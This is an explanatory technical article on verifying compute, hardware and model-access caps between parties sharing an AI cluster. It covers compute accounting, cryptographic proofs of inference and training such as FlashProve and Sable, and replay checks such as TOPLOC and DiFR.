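# Verifying compute, hardware and access limits on a shared AI system

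## What a verifiable limit on a shared AI system is

A verifiable limit on a shared AI system is a restriction on one user's computing, hardware or model access that somebody else can check without taking that user's word for it. Most proposals for such limits come from work on AI governance, and most start with computing power. Large AI models run on specialised chips called accelerators. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for monitoring these chips rather than data or algorithms: advanced AI requires them, large clusters of them are comparatively easy to spot, and nobody can copy a chip like a file.

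Governments have already written rules based on the amount of compute used. For a time, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites this rule as an example of a compute threshold. A reporting rule relies on the developer's own count, but a verifiable limit has to work even if the developer deliberately miscounts.

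The limited party is the user under the cap, and the counterparty is the other user, who needs assurance that the cap holds. The prover runs the hardware under inspection. The verifier, which may be the counterparty or an outsider, checks the prover's claims. The declared workload is the work that the prover reports, and covert compute is anything else that runs on the system.

### Forms of sharing

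The simplest arrangement is joint ownership, in which two states or companies buy a cluster together and divide its time. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this pooling resources and judge it already verifiable, because a joint institution tends by design to give its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the shared resources. Their judgement concerns whether the machines serve the agreed purpose at all. Joint ownership alone does not settle finer questions, such as whether one member took 12 per cent of the time when it was due 10.

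Sharing can also mean that one party owns a model and serves it to two users on different terms, usually through an API. An API is an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. The owner can meter every request, while the customer sees little beyond the answers. Harack and colleagues point out that the customer wants evidence that the agreed model is answering and that nobody is copying its data, while the owner wants evidence that the customer is not reselling access.

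One party's hardware may also be located in another party's territory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers American chips in foreign data centres, where the US government might one day make it a condition of sale that the operator limits how much computing it provides to certain customers. (As of July 2026, US export rules did not regulate cloud access directly.) *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case in which a developer's model runs on chips controlled by another state, which can query the model in private but cannot alter it or pass it on. In these cases, the party that controls the building can open the racks and may also have a reason to cheat.

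### What a limit can count

Limits on compute come in several units. The most basic is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula a cloud company would use for each customer:

operations = peak rate per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak rate that a chip achieves. A total is the amount of work a customer did over a month, while a rate is the capacity the customer had at any one moment. A cap on one does not cap the other. For example, a small cluster can reach a large total if it runs for long enough.

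Chip-hours are easier to count, because cloud companies bill by them, but they don't measure what the chips were doing. Customers' invoices list tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Two rules of thumb convert tokens to operations. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because calculating how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations as running the model, in addition to the run itself. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token when running and 6 × 10^11 in training. These figures are approximate, partly because very long inputs require extra operations. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters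 count. A token cap therefore limits computation only if it also specifies the model.

Limits on hardware restrict the number of chips, their memory, or the speed of the links between them. The links matter because chips that train one large model together must exchange data constantly, so poor connections make the same number of chips much less useful. Petrie and colleagues suggest that users might not need to account for their work in detail if they can show that their chips sit in small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside. This would help verifiers, who can check existing wiring more easily than a month of past activity.

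Access limits restrict which model a party may use, which tools the model may call (such as a web browser or a program that runs code), and which outputs the party may take away. An egress limit caps how much information may leave the system. A party can comply with an access limit while breaking a compute limit, or vice versa. Neither kind of limit determines what the party can accomplish, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations.

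### Two parties and a thousand chips

Suppose that A and B jointly own 1,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the cluster can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in thirty days. B runs the site, and the agreement allows B to use one named model and at most a tenth of that capacity, which is 2.6 × 10^23 operations. B is therefore both the limited party and the prover, and A is the counterparty.

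For a 100-billion-parameter model, B's allowance would cover about 1.3 trillion tokens of ordinary use or training on about 430 billion tokens. A tenth of the cluster is 72,000 chip-hours.

A must be shown that B takes no more than the limit allows, and B must be shown that it gets the agreed model and the agreed share and that the checking does not expose its data. If A supplied the model in sealed form, B cannot look inside to check whether it is the agreed model or a cheaper substitute, so A must prove that it is the agreed one.

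Even this small agreement is ambiguous, because chips rarely reach their peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, a hundred chips running all month would perform only about 10^23 operations, and B would need 250 chips to use up its allowance. The agreement therefore has to specify whether the limit is a tenth of the chips or a tenth of the peak operations.

The peak also depends on the number format the chip uses. Kimpson and colleagues report that Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator, has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If the chips in the example had the same ratio and the agreement assumed 16-bit arithmetic, B could switch to 8-bit integers and perform twice the operations in the same chip-hours.

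### Why a cap is harder to prove than work

Most of the evidence a computer can produce about itself shows that something happened. In a proof of useful work, for example, a machine solves a real task and, with little extra computation, produces evidence that it did the computing. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) requires that a cheating prover who runs sufficiently faster than an honest one, and so does too little computing, be unlikely to pass. This establishes only a minimum amount of computing, because a prover who completes the task and then runs something else for the rest of the month passes just as well. Kimpson and colleagues likewise describe these schemes as giving only lower bounds on declared work.

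To show that it has kept to a cap, a state has to show that nothing ran beyond what the cap allows. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it may have to hand over a great deal of evidence and still leave room for doubt. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof.

A prover's claim that it did no covert work can be verified, at least in part, because computing capacity is finite. If the verifier knows how much computation the machines could have done, each operation the prover can account for reduces the capacity that could have gone to covert work. This method is called compute accounting. Petrie and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which verified workloads and verified idle time add up to the data centre's full capacity.

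Suppose B proves beyond doubt that it ran 2.6 × 10^23 operations on the named model. Some 2.3 × 10^24 operations of capacity remain unexplained. A knows what it ran itself, say 2.1 × 10^24, which leaves about 2.3 × 10^23. Either that capacity sat idle or B used it and took nearly double its share, and A cannot tell which from B's proof. A cap on B therefore cannot be checked from B's records alone. The verifier also needs evidence about idle time and about A's own use, so if the verifier is an outsider, A will have to disclose its records as well.

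A declared compute figure can differ from the measured one even when no one has cheated. Chips often repeat steps during training to save memory, so they may perform more operations than the model requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needs 10^25 operations on paper but takes 1.5 × 10^25 on the hardware. If the declaration used the first figure, a verifier who measured the chips' activity would find 50% more operations than declared. The parties therefore need to agree whether to count the operations the model requires or the operations the chips perform.

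### The four subgoals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into four subgoals. The paper is about treaties between states, but the same division applies to A and B.

- **1A. Declared work is as claimed.** If B reports that it ran the named model on certain inputs and got certain outputs, it really did.
- **1B. Declared work complies.** An accurate report can still describe a violation, such as the use of a forbidden model or of 3 × 10^23 operations.
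- **2A. Known sites are fully accounted for.** Nothing of consequence ran on the 1,000 chips beyond what the parties declared.
- **2B. No hidden sites exist.** B has no undeclared cluster, in the same building or elsewhere, on which it could break the rules.

If all four subgoals are met, compliance follows logically. In practice, each is met with some probability, and a cheater will target the one that is easiest to violate. A scheme that would catch 99 per cent of violations under three subgoals and 30 per cent under the fourth is therefore only about 30 per cent effective. Baker and colleagues note an exception, which is that small violations under several subgoals can add up to a large one. They propose setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the threshold for the whole.

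Not every agreement needs all four. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device that records a cluster's traffic, addresses 1A and 2A and leaves undeclared hardware out of scope. For A and B, the importance of 2B depends on how the agreement is worded. If the cap covers only the jointly owned machines, B's private chips elsewhere do not breach it. But if the cap is meant to limit B's total use of the named model, a copy running in another building would defeat the agreement even if all the shared site's records were in order. Avellar and Grunewald describe the same problem in the cloud, where a customer can split its work among several companies so that each sees only modest use. They propose that the companies share information.

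Scale is a bigger worry. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for thousands of chips running for several months, and they warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from noise with methods based on sampling and approximation. The cluster in the example is smaller than that, and B's share is a tenth of it. If the verifier can account for the cluster's total to within 5 per cent, the error can be up to 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is half of B's limit.

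### Hashes, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Several tools from cryptography and chip design recur in attempts to meet these subgoals. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives it too. B can therefore use a hash as a commitment to its records. B sends A the hash today, keeps the records private, and cannot later swap them for different ones without A noticing. If the contents are easy to guess, B mixes in a random number before hashing so that A cannot test guesses against the hash. As Harack and colleagues explain, B can commit to many records and then reveal only the few that the verifier picks. A commitment does not show that the records are true, because B can also commit to a false log.

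A hash of a model's parameters also works as a fingerprint for the named model. Matching hashes show that two models are identical. Even a slight change to one parameter changes the whole hash, so different hashes do not show that the models differ in any way that matters.

In remote attestation, a chip uses its secret key to sign a report of which software it is running. A related feature, the trusted execution environment, is an isolated region of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. Computing inside such a region is called confidential computing, and it addresses B's concern about its data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could inspect the code beforehand and then run it on private data from more than one organisation,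 without showing that data to each other.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B could in principle use one to prove that certain outputs came from the model with the agreed fingerprint while keeping both its inputs and outputs secret. Generating such proofs takes a lot of computation, and *Game of Coding* (2026) adds that most systems for proving computations require exact arithmetic, whereas AI models use rounded numbers.

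### Three meanings of "provably"

People call a limit "provable" when any of these tools supports it, so the word covers guarantees that fail in different ways.

A mathematical proof requires no trust in B's chips or staff. A can check it on its own computer, and it fails only if someone finds a flaw in the method or solves a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. However, such a proof usually shows only that a particular computation took place.

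A guarantee from trusted hardware holds only if the manufacturer built the chip honestly and the secret key stays secret while the chip sits for a month in B's building. Its strength depends on who B is. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on it against a determined great power, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would hold against every state. A might reasonably accept the chip's signed report if B is a university, but give the same report little weight if B is a government with its own chip laboratory.

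A verifier can gain statistical confidence by checking a sample of the declared work. Suppose B divides its declared work into 10,000 segments, commits to all of them, and has falsified 100. If the verifier picks 300 segments at random and runs them again on trusted hardware (re-execution), it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. If B falsified only 10, the chance drops to about 26 per cent. Checking more segments raises both figures, but it cannot detect work that B never declared.

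## Mathematical proofs of what a model computed

In a mathematical proof of what a model computed, the prover attaches a file to the model's reply, and anyone can run a short program on that file to check that the named model produced the reply. For years, these proofs took far too long to produce for any model people wanted to use. By late 2026, proving was fast enough for B to prove a useful sample of its work, though not all of it.

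### Turning a model's run into equations

Running a language model mostly means multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Some matrices hold the model's parameters, also called weights, and others hold what the model has computed so far from the prompt. Proving that a run happened as described takes five steps.

1. The prover commits to the weights, once per model.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to all the intermediate results, which together make up the trace.
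3. It expresses each layer of the model as equations that an honest trace must satisfy.
4. The verifier picks random numbers, and the prover shows what the equations come to at those numbers.
5. The verifier compares the results with the commitments, which takes far less work than running the model.

Random numbers help because a wrong answer almost never passes a random test. Suppose matrix M has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix N has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover announces that MN has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To test this without redoing the multiplication, the verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2). It multiplies N by r to get (17, 23), then multiplies M by that result to get (63, 143). Multiplying the announced product by r also gives (63, 143), so the product passes. If the prover had announced 51 instead of 50, multiplying the announced product by r would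 have given (63, 145), and the product would have failed.

The prover has to commit to the product before anyone picks r. A prover who knew r in advance could have announced 41 and 51 in the bottom row, because 41 + 2 × 51 is also 143. A wrong product can still pass by chance. For example, r = (1, 0) would have multiplied the second column by zero, so the check would have missed the 51. If each entry of r can take any of p values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, so real systems choose from a very large range. The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications, while the check takes about 3 × 10^8.

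Provers usually work with remainders after division by a large prime number. Different numbers can leave the same remainder (50 and 57 both leave 1 after division by 7), so a cheat could swap one for the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system with a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves bounds on every intermediate quantity, so that an equation between remainders holds only if the same equation holds between the original numbers.

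### Sum-check and lookup arguments

The check of MN still requires the verifier to read both matrices, so it is no use when the weights are secret or number in the hundreds of billions. Sum-check, a technique from the early 1990s, avoids this by letting a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a huge table while the verifier learns the table's value at only one point.

The four entries of MN add up to 134. The formula f(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy gives each entry, where x is the row and y is the column, both counted from 0, so f(0, 0) = 19 and f(1, 1) = 50. The formula also has values outside the table, such as at x = 3, and sum-check relies on these values.

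In the first round, the prover adds each row and sends the line 41 + 52x. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 41 and 93, add to 134. It then picks a random x, say 3, where the line has the value 197. In the second round, the prover sends f(3, y), which is the line 91 + 15y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 91 and 106, add to 197. It then picks a random y, say 2, where this line has the value 121. Finally, the prover opens its commitment at the point (3, 2), and the committed table gives 121.

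If the prover had claimed a sum of 135, it would have needed a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 135. Such a line can meet the true one at no more than one point. With 41 + 53x, for example, the value at x = 3 is 200 instead of 197. The prover then has to defend that false value in the next round, and unless it is very lucky, its last claim will not match the committed table. Each round halves the table, so a trillion entries take about 40 rounds.

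Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, so sum-check can turn a claim about a layer's output into one claim about the layer's weights and another about its input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the proof repeats this step layer by layer, working backwards from the reply to the prompt, which the verifier already has.

Models also round numbers and apply functions such as the exponential, which additions and multiplications alone do not describe well. For these steps the parties agree on a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every such step in the trace appears in the table. This is a lookup argument. Suppose the permitted values are 1, 4 and 9, and the run used 4, 4 and 9. The prover commits to the counts 0, 2 and 1. The verifier then picks a random Z, say 10, and compares two sums:

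1/(10 − 4) + 1/(10 − 4) + 1/(10 − 9) = 0/(10 − 1) + 2/(10 − 4) + 1/(10 − 9)

Both sides equal 4/3. If the run had used 5 in place of one of the 4s, the left side would have been 41/30, and counts that the prover had committed to beforehand could match it only at a few unlucky values of Z. For a function, each table entry is a pair of numbers, which is merged into one number using another random number.

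Even this method has trouble with large models. Solberg counts about 7 × 10^11 lookups in one run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 16,384 tokens, which is more than the prime. A value that occurs as many times as the prime would count as zero, so the system has to split the lookups into groups of about a billion.

The two sides don't have to exchange messages. The prover can derive each "random" number by hashing everything it has committed to so far, and anyone can check the finished proof later. A cheating prover could retry until the hash came out in its favor, so designers aim for very small error rates; Solberg's is about 2^−103.

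### FlashProve and the fall in cost

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, combined sum-check and lookups for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, give its cost as just under 15 minutes per proof, with a proof of about 200 kilobytes. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference (the running of a trained model), and as infeasible for large models.

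Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which appeared on 2 November 2026, as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Customers could detect whether the provider had substituted a cheaper model, and the proofs could also help check compliance with "AI pacing requirements", which would limit the speed of AI development. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

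The prover ran on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre accelerator, and processed about 110 tokens per second. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports a proof of 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest the system accepts. Checking the proof without a graphics chip took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and the provider has to do it again after about 16 million requests.

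According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds, making it more than 5,000 times faster. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the speed to three engineering choices. The prover's work grows with the 17 billion active parameters rather than all 400 billion, it handles finished requests in batches, and it streams the weights from ordinary memory so that one accelerator is enough. Batching raised the prover's speed from 17 tokens per second with a single request to 111 with 24 requests at a time.

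Proving a model's computation still takes about 70 to 95 times as much accelerator time as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, takes to read a prompt of the same length. The ratio would be lower if the comparison were with a whole conversation, because writing a reply takes more time per token than reading a prompt. The chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together, but it has to write a reply one token at a time.

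### What a FlashProve proof covers

The speed of 110 tokens per second counts all the text in the window, which the prover has to run through its equations for each proof. By default, Solberg explains, each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice to follow that text. At full speed and with full windows, one H100 therefore verifies one new token roughly every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply with no measurable loss of speed, but it accepts tokens other than the model's top choice, within limits the parties set. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that passing this looser test does not establish how the text was produced.

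The model that FlashProve's proofs cover also differs slightly from the one that companies serve. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds at every step, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests the chip handles at once. FlashProve uses exact integer arithmetic instead. Anthropic's team compared 192 replies from conventional inference with the integer model's top choices, and Ticong reports that none matched at every position. These mismatches don't show that anyone had swapped the model, because the integer model's top choice also differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions on two sets of ordinary text. If such differences were independent at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match at every position only about once in 1,100 cases.

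B can therefore either serve the integer version, so that honest replies pass the strict test, or keep its usual software and rely on the loose test. The strict test rules out random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. FlashProve also does not detect when the provider has cut a reply short, because the shortened reply passes as complete.

Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument, and also wrote a slow verifier in Lean. The fast verifier for daily use has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the running code. A bug in the fast verifier could let a false proof through. A bug in the prover should not, but it might expose the model's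 weights. The time a proof takes might also expose them, and Infobae says the team left that problem for later.

A valid proof also depends on having the right commitment, the fingerprint of the model's weights. If A gets the commitment from B, it learns only that B used the same weights throughout. Ticong recommends getting it from a trusted party that vouches for the model. In the shared cluster, the natural solution is to write the commitment into the agreement.

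### Whole replies, native arithmetic and cheaper checks

Sable also uses integers, but a single proof covers the entire reply, including every token, the rule for stopping and any random sampling. The sampling uses a seed that includes a number from the customer, so the provider can't choose the seed freely. On one graphics card, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, and 398 seconds to prove a 16,384-token run. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same computation in Sable's own serving software, and Solberg puts the cost of the shorter proof at 6.4 cents.

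Sable gains exactness but loses some accuracy. On a standard text set, its integer version of the model made the same top choice as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points each on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the effect on practical use may be small. A more serious limitation is that the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and after about 20,000 proofs a secret model would no longer be secret. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for open models and for auditors who can handle proofs of 106 to 477 mebibytes.

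In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to replacing the served model with an integer model. (Song is an independent researcher, and the system is not a new version from Anthropic.) An honest provider running normal software will sometimes be unable to prove its reply because the integer model gives a different result. Such a failure also leaks information, because it depends on the model's hidden internal values. FlashProve-Next therefore leaves the serving software unchanged, records the trace, and afterwards proves that a random sample of the steps is correct within a rounding tolerance. Replay on trusted hardware can also allow for rounding, but it requires the verifier to have the weights. Across five models and about 3.8 million blocks and rows of computation, Song's tolerances rejected no honest step.

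Song relies on random sampling, so at the default setting a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. This setting makes sense against a provider that routes whole requests to a cheaper model, since every step of such a response is wrong. If at least half the steps are bad, the probability that 105 random samples all miss them is at most 2^−105. Cutting the tolerated share to a tenth requires 2,073 samples in total instead of 315, which makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song also estimates that one cheat designed against these checks could avoid about 70 per cent of the work on a prompt, and its guarantee does not cover this cheat. So far, the evidence comes from small models. A proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and tests on models with 4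 and 30 billion parameters covered only reduced versions of the task.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampling to whole layers of an integer model and extends it to Llama-2-70B, though with only a single run at that size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) gives up full proofs entirely. The prover commits to the trace, then opens a few values along randomly chosen paths through the network. This cut the prover's work from minutes to milliseconds in tests with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

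The trade-off is a weaker guarantee for any single reply, which may not matter much for an agreement that runs for a month. If each check had only a 5 per cent chance of exposing a substitute model, a hundred independent checks would expose it with a probability of more than 99 per cent. But in an important dispute, where a single forged reply could matter, A would want a full proof.

### Proofs of training

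If B may train on its share of the cluster, A will want evidence about training as well. This is much harder to supply, because each training step runs the model, works backwards to find the corrections and then updates the weights, and a large run has many thousands of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the computing resources that earlier systems need alongside those its own system needs. The term "proof of training" covers quite different statements.

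| System | Model | What the proof establishes | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | A declared algorithm, run on committed data, produced the committed model | 600 seconds |
| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | The prover carried out the training steps correctly | 882 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | The committed model attains a stated score on text that the auditor chose | 41 to 59 seconds |

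At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years for a model roughly one ten-thousandth the size of the one in B's agreement.

zkLLMPoT avoids the problem by leaving the training out. The auditor picks a measure, usually the loss, which is low when the model predicts text well. The trainer commits to the finished model, and only then does the auditor reveal the test text, so the trainer can't tune the model to it. The trainer proves the equation v = L(f(S)), where f is the committed model, S the test text, L the measure and v the score. The proving times are totals from separate benchmarks of the main operations on artificial data, at a length of 512 tokens. By the same method, Liang and colleagues arrive at 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters, with some of the costs interpolated.

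A score of this kind does not limit how much computing B does. A model that took 10^23 operations to train and one that took 10^25 satisfy the same equation if they reach the same loss. B could also commit to a mediocre model and keep a better one secret. The method suits a party that wants to show how good its model is, but under a cap B has an incentive to hide it.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a design for verifying the main training phase of the largest models that use every parameter for each token. The trainer commits to a specification before the run starts and to intermediate results as it proceeds. One proof covers the starting state, others cover individual steps in the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, and a third type shows that the run followed agreed rules throughout. The design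 also relies on observing traffic between machines, so it is not purely mathematical.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to develop and would slow training by less than 10 per cent. Nobody has yet built such a system, and the paper lists thirteen open problems. FlashProve's progress makes the timetable easier to believe, but it covers one pass through a model that has already been trained, and its overhead is at least 7,000 per cent.

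### Proofs and B's cap

Suppose B's declared requests keep a hundred of the 1,000 chips busy for the whole month. If FlashProve's ratio held for the named model, proving every request would keep another 7,000 to 9,500 chips busy. Proving one request in a thousand would take only seven to ten chips. Even this small sample would be strong evidence if A chose the requests at random after B had committed to the full list. B's 1.3 trillion tokens fill about 1.3 billion windows of 1,024 tokens. If B had used a different model for 3,000 of those windows, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Checking the 1.3 million proofs would occupy about eleven processor cores for the month. Because proving is itself a heavy computation on shared chips, the agreement should also state whose allowance it counts against.

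B may also dislike the arrangement because A would see B's data in every request it sampled, unless the two appointed an outsider to check the proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but whoever checks a proof needs the prompt and the reply. Of the assurances the two parties need, these proofs are best suited to assuring B that it is getting the agreed model. If A supplied the model in sealed form and the sealed software generated the proofs, B could check them against its own prompts and replies, and A's weights would stay secret.

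For A, the proofs cover the first of the four subgoals, confirming that declared work is as claimed, and part of the second, because they identify the model that B used. Like other proofs of work done, they give no evidence about anything else that ran on the same chips.

The proofs are also less useful for compute accounting than they appear. Song states that a proof shows possession of a correct trace, not which chip produced it. If B ran its declared requests in another building, A would still subtract them from the shared cluster's capacity, and B's hundred chips would be free for covert compute. Sampling can also miss skipped work. If B skipped almost half of its declared 2.6 × 10^23 operations while staying within FlashProve-Next's default tolerance, A would credit it with about 1.3 × 10^23 operations that never took place.

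Gong and colleagues show that a prover can produce a valid proof without doing the declared amount of work. They stress that the proofs are sound, and their result does not cover models whose weights are public or whose fingerprint matches a known reference. A can therefore protect itself by insisting on a model whose weights it supplied or has inspected, but if B brings a secret model, A should not infer the amount of computing from the model's stated size. A also needs separate evidence of where the declared work ran before counting it against the shared chips. Remote attestation can provide some of that evidence with far less overhead, if A trusts the company that made the chips.

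## Replay experiments and compute accounting

The verifier can check declared work with fewer resources by rerunning some of it, which is called re-execution or replay. B commits to the input, output and random seed of every request. (A seed is the number a computer uses to generate its "random" choices, so anyone with the seed can repeat them.) The verifier picks some records at random, B opens them, and a machine that both sides trust reruns them on the agreed model. If B used a different model, the results should differ.

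Rerunning one in a thousand of B's requests would take one chip about three days, while proving the same requests would occupy seven to ten chips all month. But rerunning them requires giving a trusted machine the model's weights as well as B's prompts and replies. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small cluster that both sides guard. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on agreements between rival states, proposes repeating each check on several different trusted machines, so that one compromised machine could not decide the result.

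B also has to keep its records until the verifier makes its choice. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage adds at most 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model. Privacy is a harder problem, since the prompts may contain medical or classified data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for only a few days, or letting large customers keep their own.

### Why honest reruns differ

An honest prover would often fail a test that requires the rerun to give exactly the same reply, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

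The order of arithmetic operations depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests processed together. In some mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in a batch can also affect which part of the model processes a token. The resulting numerical differences are usually tiny, but occasionally one changes which token the model chooses, and the rest of the reply then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and produced 80 different replies.

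The verifier therefore feeds B's finished reply to the model along with the prompt, instead of generating a new reply. It checks each token given the text before it, so one mismatched token doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. This is also faster than generating the reply again, usually by three to five times according to Karvonen and colleagues. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on computers that the organisers did not trust, reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

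Another solution is to remove the differences. Baker and colleagues list six causes and a remedy for each. B can record its seeds, the verifier can replay whole batches, and both can use integer arithmetic with the same rules for rounding and overflow. The remaining cause is hardware faults, which are rare enough that the verifier can repeat a suspicious calculation. Software that fixes the order of floating-point steps also works if both sides use the same type of chip. According to a reader's comment on Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026), the first version of such software had an overhead of about 60 per cent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has since reported minimal overhead.

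A and B could specify the chip and software in their agreement, which makes exact matching realistic for them. A verifier who handles several kinds of chip needs a test that allows some mismatch.

### TOPLOC and DiFR

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Rounding disturbs small activations more than large ones, so the prover records only the 128 largest values in the last layer, once every 32 tokens. It encodes them as a 258-byte polynomial, whereas the full set of activations would take 262 kilobytes. The verifier recomputes the values and checks their exponents (their rough size) and remaining digits against the record. The record fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.

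Ong and colleagues tested honest reruns on three small open models, two types of chip and three versions of the software for one part of the model. Honest reruns had at most 28 mismatched exponents, compared with at least 125 when a different model had written the text and at least 67 when someone had secretly added an instruction to the prompt. The test therefore raised no false alarms and caught every changed model and hidden instruction. Ong and colleagues had chosen the thresholds after studying some of the same error statistics, which partly explains the lack of false alarms, so the wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the test works.

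The gap narrows for subtler changes. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and they expect slight fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model) to be hard to detect. A deeper problem is that matching activations show only that the named model read a text, not that it wrote it. If a smaller model wrote B's replies and the named model only read them, the records would still pass. Reading takes less chip time than writing, so B could use the freed chip time for covert compute.

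Karvonen and colleagues close this gap with Token-DiFR, which uses the seed to check the choice of each token. Most software for running language models adds random noise to the score of every possible token and picks the highest total. Suppose the model scores "river" at 4.0 and "stream" at 3.5, and the noise generated from the seed adds 0.2 and 0.69. The totals are 4.20 and 4.19, so the verifier expects "river". If B reported "stream", the difference is only 0.01, which rounding could explain. If B reported "bridge", with a total of 1.1, the difference is 3.1, which rounding could not plausibly explain. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens.

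Tests that ignore the seed are easier to evade. One such test measures how unlikely the reply's tokens are, on average, under the named model. A provider can match the expected average with a cheaper model by adjusting how randomly that model picks tokens. Token-DiFR still detected the cheaper model after this adjustment.

The main experiment tested three open models in nine setups each, with about a million tokens per setup. Some setups ran the model as specified but used different chips or software. Others compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, compressed its stored intermediate results to 8 bits, used the wrong seed or made the token choices slightly more random. Karvonen and colleagues judged the detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. For the two models with 8 billion parameters, Token-DiFR reliably detected 4-bit compression and wrong seeds within 100 to 500 tokens. Detecting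 the 8-bit compression usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

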